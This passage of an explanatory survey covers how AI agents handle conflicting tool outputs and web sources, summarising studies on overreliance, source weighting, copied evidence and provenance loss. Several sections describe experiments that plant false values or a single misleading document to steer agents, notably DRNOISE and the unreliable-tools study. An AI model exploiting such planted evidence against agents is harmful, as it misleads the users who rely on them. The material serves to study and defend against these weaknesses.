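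### How a correct output leads to a wrong answer

A model can abandon a correct answer even when the tool's output is also correct, as one of Zhao and colleagues' cases shows. The model was given a multiple-choice question about the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85, written $\binom{85}{82}$. Choosing 82 things to keep is the same as choosing 3 to leave out, so $\binom{85}{82} = \binom{85}{3} = 98{,}770$. One option gave only the number, while the correct option accepted both the number and the expression $\binom{85}{3}$. The model initially gave the correct option a probability of over 99%. It then ran Python, which returned 98,770 for both $\binom{85}{82}$ and $\binom{85}{3}$. After reading this output, the model switched to the option with only the number, with 99% confidence, on the grounds that a single value was more direct.

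Three experts examined 240 runs in which a model used a tool and answered wrongly. They judged that in 15.0% of the runs, the model misinterpreted correct evidence, as in the $\binom{85}{82}$ case. In 34.6%, the model used contradictory evidence in its answer anyway. In 24.6%, it treated irrelevant evidence as support, and in 15.4% it took partial evidence at face value. The remaining 10.4% were unclear.

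These shares are approximate, since the experts agreed only moderately, and the mix varied a lot between models. The scheme also had no category for false outputs, so it can't show how often the tool caused the error. It does show that many errors arise when the model decides what an output means for the question, and a more accurate tool would not prevent those.

The model's confidence is a poor warning sign here. In a larger automatic audit of 5,725 wrong answers, GPT-5 judged that the tool evidence contradicted the answer or was irrelevant to it in about 3,500 cases. In 98% of those cases, the model still gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80%.

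### The same clue in different frames

If a model gives tool outputs too much authority, changing how a claim is presented should change how often the model adopts it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on questions where tool use had turned a confident right answer into a wrong one. Annotators condensed the misleading information from each failed run into a one- or two-sentence clue pointing to one wrong option. The researchers then switched off the tools and gave the model the same clue, word for word, in four frames.

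The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer, in per cent.

| Frame | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Nemotron 30B | Qwen3.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tool reports the clue | 77.0 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 49.8 |
| The clue is reference information | 63.7 | 26.8 | 41.9 | 44.1 |
| The model's earlier reasoning may have missed the clue | 78.6 | 44.1 | 85.0 | 69.2 |
| A tool reports the clue, with a warning that tools can be wrong | 37.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 19.1 |

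The framing clearly matters, because the content of the clue was identical. Asking twice doesn't fully explain the effect, since Qwen3-Coder changed its answer in at most 10% of cases in a control without the clue. But the results don't show that the word "tool" is especially persuasive. Qwen3.5-9B was twice as likely to accept the clue when it was presented as reference information rather than as a tool output, and the most effective framing on average was the suggestion that the model had overlooked something. This fits Bronder's finding that a model adopts a false claim from plain text as readily as from a tool output if its instructions point to it.

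The warning worked much better here than the "unchecked" label did in Bronder's experiment. One likely reason is that these models already knew the right answer, while Bronder's item was fictional. This experiment used only misleading clues, so it can't show whether the warning would also make a model reject correct outputs. A developer who wants to add such a warning should test it with both correct and misleading outputs. The flip rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers picked questions on which a model had already gone wrong.

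### Letting confidence decide

An agent at work doesn't know the correct answer, so it can't calculate the threshold in the theorem. Zhao and colleagues' practical substitute, CASE, compares how certain the model ends up with and without the tool. The model answers the question once from internal knowledge and once with tools. For each run, the software takes the final probabilities $p(a)$ over the set of options $A$ and calculates a certainty score

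$$c = 1 - \frac{H}{\log |A|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{a \in A} p(a) \log p(a)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one option and largest when it is spread evenly. A model that splits its probability evenly between two of four options scores 0.5. In the basic version, CASE picks the answer with the higher score. With a larger budget, it adds up the scores for each answer. If the two approaches disagree, it reruns the one that is losing. If they agree by a small margin, it reruns the one with the less settled result.

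With one run using tools and one without, CASE reached 57.3% accuracy for Qwen3-Coder-30B, compared with 53.6% for choosing at random whenever the two answers differed. For the other two models, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.5% and from 44.0% to 46.0%. Depending on the model, CASE chose the right answer in 60% to 81% of cases where only the answer without tools was right, and in 51% to 71% where only the answer with tools was right, so it wasn't just favouring one side.

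The improvement is modest for two reasons. In over 40% of disagreements, both answers were wrong, so choosing between them could not help. The model's certainty is also a weak guide when it is high for both answers. For $\binom{85}{82}$, the model was over 99% sure of the right answer before the tool call and 99% sure of the wrong one after it. The method also needs at least two runs per question and access to the model's probabilities.

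*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) is a precursor to this idea. It planted errors in documents and found that, in cases where the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Models adopted the false answer more often when they were less sure of their own. Choosing between the model's answer and the document's by relative confidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%.

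### Which side is usually right

*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) measured how often tool-based answers disagree with a model's internal knowledge. Seven models answered each question twice, once with instructions to use only internal knowledge and once with instructions to use only tools. A question counted as a tool-memory conflict if the two answers differed.

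Cheng and colleagues list three causes of conflict between a tool's output and what the model already knows. The two may date from different times, the tool may return false information, or the model may misuse the tool by choosing the wrong one, giving it the wrong arguments or misreading the result. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science, where a small difference in a number changes the answer, and least common in the humanities and social sciences.

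The table gives the share of all questions, in per cent, that led to a conflict, and which side was right.

| Model | Conflicts | Only the tool answer right | Only the memory answer right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| Watt 8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
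| QwQ 32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3 8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |

For the first three models, the tool answer was right two to three times as often as the remembered one. For the other four, the remembered answer was right more often, by a very large margin for Groq-Llama-3 8B. A calculator doesn't get worse when a weaker model uses it, so these four models probably called their tools badly. The reliability $r$ in the switching rule therefore depends on both the model and the tool, and a developer who changes the model has to estimate it again.

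Cheng and colleagues then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to settle the conflict. GPT-4o erred in 41.9% of the cases where only the tool's answer was right and in 41.7% of those where only the answer from memory was right. It chose correctly about 58% of the time, whereas always taking the tool's answer would have been right in 73% of the same cases. The small models hardly ever followed the tool, so they almost never made errors by following it.

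None of the remedies that Cheng and colleagues tried solved the problem. A prompt that warned of misinformation lowered GPT-4o's conflict rate from 14.1% to 13.8%, while presenting the material as someone's opinion raised it to 14.7%. Retrieving extra documents helped most, lowering GPT-4o's rate to 11.5% and QwQ's from 75.4% to 55.7%. A lower conflict rate means only that the two answers match more often, and matching answers can both be wrong. These models are at least two generations old, so the general lesson about $r$ will probably stay accurate for longer than the percentages.

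Ignoring a correct tool output is as much a mistake as accepting a wrong one. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models that had learned to solve mathematics problems with code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the code's result, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In one example, the task was to find the squared distance from the origin to the nearest point on a curve. The code correctly returned 17, but the model had reasoned its way to 18 and gave that as its answer. Ignored correct results accounted for at least 15% of the errors for every model and test in the study.

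Their remedy estimates the reliability of each result from the code that produced it. While the model writes code, the software records the probability of the model's most likely token at each position and takes the geometric mean. A low mean suggests that the model was unsure what to write. If the mean is above a set threshold, the software inserts an instruction to accept the result and answer. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to use the result to rethink the reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models, without further training. ReTool's 32-billion-parameter model gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%, so its extensive practice with an accurate interpreter had evidently not taught it when to trust a result.

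The two kinds of error occurred under different conditions, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues' models often abandoned answers they had given with high confidence, on multiple-choice questions and under instructions that favoured tools. Xu and colleagues' models had usually written out a long chain of reasoning before the result arrived, and they kept to that reasoning, much as Gemma kept an answer that it could see. If that is the reason, no single warning such as "trust the tool" or "doubt the tool" will suit every agent.

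### Right answers with weaker reasoning

So far, the measure of success has been the final answer. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) examine how tools affect the reasoning behind that answer. They collected 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them to test seven models with and without a code interpreter.

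With tools, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. To judge the reasoning, the researchers looked only at solutions with the right final answer. On average, solutions written with tools left out slightly more of the steps in a reference solution (48.8% against 46.2%). A model trained to check individual steps also gave them lower scores (71.1% against 76.7%). When GPT-5 compared pairs of solutions, it chose the one written without tools in 52.4% of cases.

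Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. For example, it might test many values by program and report the smallest result, where a full solution would prove that nothing smaller is possible. With tools, models made arithmetic errors less often but made unjustified steps and assumptions more often. The researchers read 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as most at risk and found tool-induced myopia in 54%.

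The average effect is small and uneven. GPT-5 preferred the solutions with tools for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, even though Claude Opus 4 ran code on nearly every problem. Solutions with more tool calls were worse, but harder problems probably need more calls and are harder to explain well. The models also solved more problems with tools, and if the extra ones were difficult, that could explain weaker write-ups. There is good evidence that some models sometimes replace an argument with a search, but much weaker evidence that tools damage reasoning in general.

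When the answer is right, someone who needs only the number loses nothing if the solution presents a search as if it were a proof. They are better off with the tool, which raised accuracy for six of the seven models. People use calculators for the same reason, without being expected to show the long division. But a student who wants to learn the method, or an engineer who must justify a design to a colleague, also needs the argument, so such a solution misleads them even when its conclusion is true.

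A search can also lead to a wrong answer. The expression $n^2 + n + 41$ gives a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 to 39, so a program that tried only those 40 values would find no exception. At $n = 40$ it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored reasoning only where the answer was right, their results can't show how often such shortcuts fail. The higher accuracy suggests that the shortcuts usually work on competition problems, but these problems tend to have a single short answer that is easy to search for.

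The missing reasoning also makes it harder for an agent to catch mistakes. If the model leaves the whole problem to the code, it has no answer of its own to compare with the output, and so no conflict between the two that could reveal an error.

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. A one-sentence instruction to treat code results as hints improved the model's reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost to the level without tools. Training on pairs of solutions, one with a full argument and one that relied on the code, worked better. GPT-5 rated the retrained model's solutions higher than the original's in 58% of comparisons, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%. The retrained model gave fuller arguments, but its score for individual steps still fell from 85.9% to 83.3%.

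## Combining several sources into one conclusion

An agent that has no answer of its own can still check one tool output against another. Agents doing web research are usually in this position, since the question is often about something the model never learned and a search returns ten pages at once. Combining ten pages is harder than choosing between two answers because the pages may concern slightly different questions or date from different years, and several may have copied the same mistake.

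### The steps of a synthesis

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how long the manufacturer guarantees the headphones, and the shop's records don't include the answer. A careful synthesis has six steps, although models often merge or skip some of them.

1. Collect the evidence. The agent opens the manufacturer's warranty page, the pages of two other retailers, a review from 2023 and a forum post.
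2. Extract claims that it can compare. The pages contain "24 months", "one year" and "12 months". The agent notes which model of headphones, which country and which date each claim refers to.
3. Detect conflict. The manufacturer and both retailers give 24 months. The review's "one year" and the forum post's "12 months" match each other but conflict with that.
4. Judge each source. The manufacturer sets the warranty, so its page is the closest to the fact. The retailers use the manufacturer's exact wording, so they probably copied it. The review is three years old.
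5. Combine the claims. The agent relies mainly on the manufacturer's current page, gives the retailers almost no extra weight, and puts the review's figure down to its age.
6. State what remains uncertain. The agent answers "two years" and adds that the warranty may be shorter in some countries, because it couldn't tell where the forum user lives.

### Independent sources and copies

Agreement between sources is evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand, and three sources that are each right 70% of the time all give "yes". If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of "yes" are

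$$0.7^3 : 0.3^3 = 0.343 : 0.027$$

and the probability is 0.343/0.370, or about 93%. If two of the sources copied the third, they would have given the same answer whether or not it was true. The agent then has only one source, and the probability stays at 70%.

Copying is common on the web. News sites run the same agency report, retailers paste in the manufacturer's description, and many reference sites reuse Wikipedia. Search engines rank pages by how well they match a query, so pages with the same wording tend to appear together. Five matching results may therefore repeat a claim that only one person checked, or that nobody checked.

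Reports can also be partly dependent. Two journalists at the same press conference can each mishear a figure, but if the speaker gets it wrong, both will probably print the error. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, one source issues three reports, each right 65% of the time. The researchers vary how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. The last column below converts their result into a probability, starting from even odds.

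| Correlation between errors | Three matching reports are worth | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.00 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Even a mild correlation removes much of the value. For numerical estimates with equally large, normally distributed errors, there is a standard formula: $k$ sources whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are worth

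$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten pages are worth about 1.8 independent pages. Ten more pages of the same kind would add less than 0.1, while a single page with its own origin would add 1. An agent that wants more certainty should therefore look for a different kind of source before it looks for more pages.

Instructing a model to count each source once can make its answers less accurate when the reports are independent. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction by giving four models six reports from two sources, along with the reports' reliability and correlation, and asking for a probability. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. That is almost exactly how much the instruction would raise the error of a model that otherwise answered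 perfectly. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases but improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 became less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies. Strong models can evidently do this arithmetic when they know the correlation, but search results don't provide it.

The model's internal knowledge may not be independent of its sources either. Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials with twelve models for *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* and found that a model accepts a wrong answer more readily if it was already inclined to give that answer. For example, if a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127), a model prone to the same mistake will find 137 more convincing than an equally wrong number it would never have produced. This is a particular danger when a second opinion comes from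 another copy of the same model, or from a web page that such a model wrote, because it will tend to contain the same mistakes.

### Different conflicts need different answers

When sources disagree, the right response depends on why they disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of conflict and specifies what a good answer does in each.

| Kind of conflict | Example | What a good answer does |
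|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | The biggest airport depends on whether "big" means land area or passenger numbers | Gives each valid answer and explains what it applies to |
| Real dispute | Studies and doctors disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Presents the positions neutrally |
| Outdated source | Pages give 35, 37 and 38 as the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage | Uses the most recent figure |
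| Plain error | One page dates the release of *Prison Break*'s fifth season to 30 May 2017, the day it ended; it began on 4 April | Leaves the error out |

A single rule would not work for all four. A majority vote would drop one of the two airports, although both answers are right. Presenting every conflict as a debate would give the wrong *Prison Break* date as much space as the right one. One model in the study nearly did this when it wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May.

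Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries with about nine Google results each, and language experts labelled any conflict between the results by kind. They found 115 ambiguous questions, 115 disputes, 62 cases of outdated information and only 5 plain errors. In the other 161 queries, the results agreed. The researchers picked queries that were likely to cause conflict, so these numbers don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches.

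With a standard prompt, the models responded appropriately in 59% to 68% of cases. When the prompt included the experts' label for the kind of conflict, that share rose by an average of 24 percentage points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, the share of appropriate answers to disputed questions rose from 36.2% to 87.9%. The models could evidently write a balanced answer, but often didn't recognise that the question called for one. The best model identified the kind of conflict correctly in only 65.3% of cases.

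Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the conflict correctly in 70.0% of cases, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same queries. To get more examples of plain error, the researchers took 96 queries on which the sources agreed and planted a false answer in one result. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of these as misinformation and wrongly gave the same label to 3.1% of the unaltered versions. Removing the publication dates made no measurable difference to any model. The models seem to recognise old information from phrases such as "as of" or "former", so they could easily mistake an old page without such phrases for a current one.

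Khatri and colleagues also found a smaller benefit from the experts' labels than the original study did. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave appropriate answers in 87.9% of cases without a label and 95.3% with one, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 22 in the original study. The newer study's automatic judge was more lenient, which left less room for improvement. Under a second judge, labels predicted by a model gave no benefit. Knowing the true kind of conflict clearly helps, but the size of the benefit depends on which judge grades the answers.

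### Several conflicts at once

A single search can return documents that conflict in several ways at once. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a test of this problem with 500 ambiguous questions and an average of 5.5 short documents per question. In one example, about Michael Jordan's birth year, some documents are about the basketball player, born in 1963, and one is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. Another contains a false year, 1998, which the researchers planted. A model scores only if it gives every correct answer and none of the planted ones. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 32.6% and GPT-4o-mini scored 25.0%.

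The same researchers proposed a method, MADAM-RAG, that keeps a lone document from disappearing among the others.

1. A separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from that document alone.
2. A further call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons.
3. Each copy reads the summary and keeps or revises its answer.
4. The cycle stops when no copy changes its answer, or after three rounds, and the aggregator's last summary becomes the final answer.

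The method raised scores on RAMDocs by 1.8 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. The gain was larger on FaithEval, a simpler test where only one answer is right and some documents contain misinformation. Llama's score rose from 27.3% to 43.1% on that test. But the method doesn't solve the problem of false documents outnumbering correct ones, since its accuracy still fell as the researchers added false documents. It also needs up to 18 calls to the model instead of one when it runs three rounds on five documents.

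A later version, *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), extracts an answer from each Chinese or English document, groups matching answers by fixed rules and then combines them. It beat a single call to the model on its original benchmark, but a simple program without any language model scored 100% on the same benchmark because the documents followed obvious templates. On more natural text, the pipeline did worse than a single call, because grouping answers correctly can't make up for extracting them badly.

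### What makes a source convincing to a model

A model often has to judge a source by little more than its name. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open models do this, using made-up facts about fictional people, places and organisations so that internal knowledge couldn't help. Each model read two tables that differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then measured how much the model's probabilities shifted when each table had a named source. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers.

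Repetition reversed this order. The models favoured two social media users who gave identical tables over a government agency that gave one. Compared with one table on each side, the repetition shifted their preference by about 34 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when both identical tables came from the same user, although the second copy added no evidence. It was only 6 points when a single table carried the names of two users. The models evidently responded to how often the text appeared and paid little attention to how many people had vouched for it, which is nearly the opposite of how copies should be weighed.

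Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Training a small model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table worked better, reducing its repetition bias by up to 79%. The effect may be weaker in current agents, because the models tested were older open models that had to choose without reasoning step by step.

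The relevance and position of sources also affect a model's conclusion. Earlier studies that Schuster and colleagues review found that models favour passages that are more relevant to the question. This is usually sensible, but anyone can write a page that closely matches a question. When Khatri and colleagues shuffled the search results, Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its label for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when they reran the same input.

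### Estimating how reliable a source is

A developer can estimate each source's reliability separately instead of leaving the model to judge it by appearances. With two possible answers and independent errors, each source's weight should be the log-odds of its reliability $r$, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. A source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If five of the weaker sources agree and contradict the strong one, their weights add up to only about 2.0, so the strong source still has a 54% probability of being right.

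Finding $r$ is the difficult part. The simplest method is a fixed table. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's relevance score by a weight for its type, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The researchers chose these weights by judgment for health questions and don't claim they are the best. Fixed weights are easy to inspect, but they treat careful and careless blogs alike. They would also rank a government page from 2019 above an equally relevant news article from last week.

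Another approach is to score each source and adjust the score as the source is used. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates the scores after each query, based on how it rates the documents behind the answer. The scores can distinguish between two blogs, but a source that the system rarely uses has almost no record. Unless somebody checks the answers, a persuasive mistake could also raise a source's score.

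When nobody knows the right answers, software can estimate each model's reliability from its agreement with other models. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) does this for a panel of models using expectation-maximisation. The software starts with a guess about which answers are right, estimates how often each model gives them, reweights the votes, and repeats the process until the estimates settle. A very weak model can get a negative weight, so that its vote for an answer counts against that answer. But models that share a mistake also agree with each other, so they will look reliable unless the method allows for dependence between them.

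*Beyond Confidence* (2026) runs a search agent several times and weights each run's answer by how many of its words appear in the best-matching document that the run retrieved. This penalises answers that no retrieved document supports, but it can't catch an answer that the agent copied from a false page.

### Deep-research agents and misleading pages

Deep-research agents synthesize on the largest scale. They search the web, open pages and turn what they find into a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) sets three goals that a good report must meet: the evidence should support its claims, it should use different sources consistently, and it should complete the task.

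*DRNOISE* (2026) tests how such agents handle a misleading page. It has 100 questions that an agent must answer by combining several records. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent can identify Brindle Components from a supplier directory, certificate dates and arrival records. A separate set of payment and gate records leads to the same answer. In the second version of the task, the researchers add only one short trade review, which names a different company, Orison Fabrication.

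That one document misled most agents. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3% to 26.0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7% to 1.0%. On tasks they had previously solved, agents usually switched to the planted answer. An official-looking audit report misled GPT-5.4 about as often as the trade review did. An anonymous forum post misled it in 54% of the tasks it had previously solved, compared with 84% for the trade review.

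GPT-5.4 always found at least one of the true records, but it stopped searching sooner, after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records in its context along with the false review, it answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. It could resolve the conflict, and most of the damage came from ending the search too early, at a page that looked like an answer. A general instruction to verify evidence raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. More specific instructions raised it to 67, but these told the agent to distinguish summaries from records, which almost reveals that the review is the false source.

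The test is deliberately harsh because the documents state only the false answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that gave the true answer, GPT-5.4 got 63 questions right. On the real web, some page often gives the true answer, so accuracy probably falls less in everyday use.

An agent can evidently judge evidence correctly and still not use that judgment in its answer, so stopping too early doesn't explain every failure. In two of the runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave a false answer even though it had already retrieved records that refuted it. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis found that models that correctly rejected a proposed answer to a logic problem when asked to check it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when asked to solve the problem.

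Citations let a reader check the result, but their quality varies. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews two benchmarks. On one, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. On the other, which has its own scoring rules, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

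An agent can also report a source accurately and still be wrong, because the source is wrong. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compares agents' reports with the sources they cite and with Wikipedia articles that have passed a quality review. An agent built on GPT-4.1 contradicted its own sources least often (2.94%) but contradicted Wikipedia most often (24.69%), apparently because it relied on inaccurate sources and reported them correctly.

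### How provenance gets lost

Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what has happened to it since. An agent needs this record to tell copies from independent sources, but summaries often omit it. theaiengineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* describes Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent sends out sub-agents that each search separately and return a summary. A separate step adds citations at the end.

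Suppose a sub-agent researches the headphone warranty and returns "Three sources confirm a two-year warranty." The lead agent can't tell whether these are three independent sources or one manufacturer's page and two copies. In the earlier example, that was the difference between 93% and 70%. The summary also omits the dates and countries. If a second sub-agent finds the same three pages, the lead agent may count six sources.

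*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced such losses through three open-source research systems. The researchers compared each agent's output only with what that agent had received, to find where a mistake began. An agent could invent a claim, use a claim that arrived without a citation, drop a claim's citation, or keep only some of the citations it needed. In the three systems' final reports, the cited sources supported only 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation.

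Agents made mistakes more often when they combined documents than when they summarised one. Agents that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the outputs sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and the agent that wrote research notes from those summaries made mistakes in 71%. Weaker models in some roles may explain part of this difference. But TrajectoryKit, which runs the same model in every role, has a similar gap, with error rates of 15% for single pages and 50% for research notes.

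Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. When they gave the lead agent the original extracts instead of the research notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction not to use uncited information had nearly the same effect. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Neither change noticeably lowered report quality.

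Structured notes are a more thorough remedy. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes passing on each claim in a record that also holds its source, its evidence, whether the evidence supports it, and which agents have handled it. In five-stage pipelines, these records preserved the meaning of claims better than plain text, and agents added fewer unsupported statements. In the warranty example, a record could hold the exact sentence, the page, its date, the country, and a note that the wording matches the manufacturer's. The lead agent could then group the copies and count them once.

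An activity log can't replace such notes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) notes that ordinary logs record the searches an agent made and the papers it retrieved, but not the reasoning that connects the evidence to a conclusion. A link at the end of a sentence isn't enough either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) separates five questions that existing systems often treat as one: whether a citation exists, whether its source is relevant, whether the source supports the claim, whether it contradicts the claim, and whether the agent left evidence out. Omissions are especially hard to catch from the finished report, because every citation can be accurate while the strongest counter-evidence is missing. *DeepFact* (2026) lists such omissions among research errors, along with contradictory findings that an agent presents as if they supported each other.

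Notes can also record how well the sources agree. The reference answers in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test for research agents, mark whether independent sources agree or diverge, or whether there is only one source. An agent could attach the same three labels to its own claims so readers can see which ones rely on a single source.

### When one source is enough

Synthesis uses many tokens. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's figures that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Each extra document also gives the agent another chance to misread something. If an agent reads each page correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all five pages of a five-page set correctly only 77% of the time.

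Looking for conflict between sources can create unjustified doubt. Cattan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the kind of conflict before answering. This raised its share of appropriate answers from 36.2% to 73.3% on disputed questions, but lowered it from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions where the sources agreed. An agent can also blend a right answer with a wrong one. If one page gives a warranty of 24 months and another gives 12, the average of 18 is wrong whichever page is right.

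A small pilot in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows how uninformed sources can outvote informed ones. Thirteen agents answered 128 yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only two received the passages. The others answered from memory. A majority vote was right 68.2% of the time, and the best method for combining the votes reached 72.2%, which was not significantly better. The single agent that did best on half of the questions was right 82.6% of the time on the other half. Picking that agent required known answers, but in a case like this a developer could simply have trusted the agents that had the passages.

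An agent should normally use one source when that source holds the official record of the fact. Examples are the shop's database for a delivery date, the published statute for the wording of a law, and the manufacturer's warranty page for the length of the warranty. The same information on other pages probably came from that source, so reading them adds work and possible errors but little evidence. The agent still has to check that it has the right record and the current version.

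A source is authoritative only on what it is in a position to know. A headphone manufacturer is the best source on how long its warranty lasts, but a poor one on how often its headphones break. Laboratory tests, repair records and customer complaints each provide different evidence about breakage, and combining them is worth the effort.

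## What agents do when a tool returns a wrong answer

If the shop's database holds the wrong delivery date for order 48213, the agent will repeat it, because it has nothing to compare the date with. Cases where the agent could detect the error are more revealing. To create them, researchers replace the true value in a tool's output with a false one and check whether the false value appears in the agent's answer. In an early example, *Tools Fail* (2024), models had to accept or reject a calculator's output. The 2026 experiments cover more tools and let the models work as agents.

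### False values in three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, the broadest of these experiments, Yang, Song and colleagues tested 14 models on three tasks, each with its own tool.

- For web search, agents answered 418 factual questions using real searches. Another language model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted the surrounding text. A repeated search ran into the same false answer.
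- For the sub-agent, agents had to summarise three documents and could send each one to a second model. It returned five sentences, one of them false, and never the document itself.
- For the code executor, agents solved 300 problems with a single arithmetic operation, such as a logarithm. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the program's output by a fixed factor, and also reversed the sign in half of the problems.

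The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted value appears in the final answer, counting only runs where a tool output contained it. A high rate is not necessarily a fault, since the agent may have had no other information. The override rate measures overreliance better. It is the adoption rate on questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without the tool.

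The table gives both rates in per cent, averaged over the 14 models.

| Tool | What the false output contained | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible answer, such as Olaf Scholz for Germany's current chancellor | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd value, such as "Teslan Fengrave" | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Web search | The answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" | 12.6 | 6.6 |
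| Sub-agent | A false claim in place of a main claim | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Sub-agent | A false claim next to the true ones | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code executor | Numbers wrong by a factor of 1.01 to 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code executor | Numbers wrong by a factor of about 2 to 101 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

The models filtered out some nonsense. They accepted an invented chancellor's name about three times as often as the number 11, probably because an unfamiliar name could belong to someone who took office after the models were trained, while a number couldn't be a chancellor's name. But one run in eight still ended with an answer to a different question.

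No model resisted wrong outputs from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the mildly wrong numbers from the code executor but 67.7% of the plausible false search answers. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, yet a wrong tool output replaced its answer on 60.2% of the problems it could solve.

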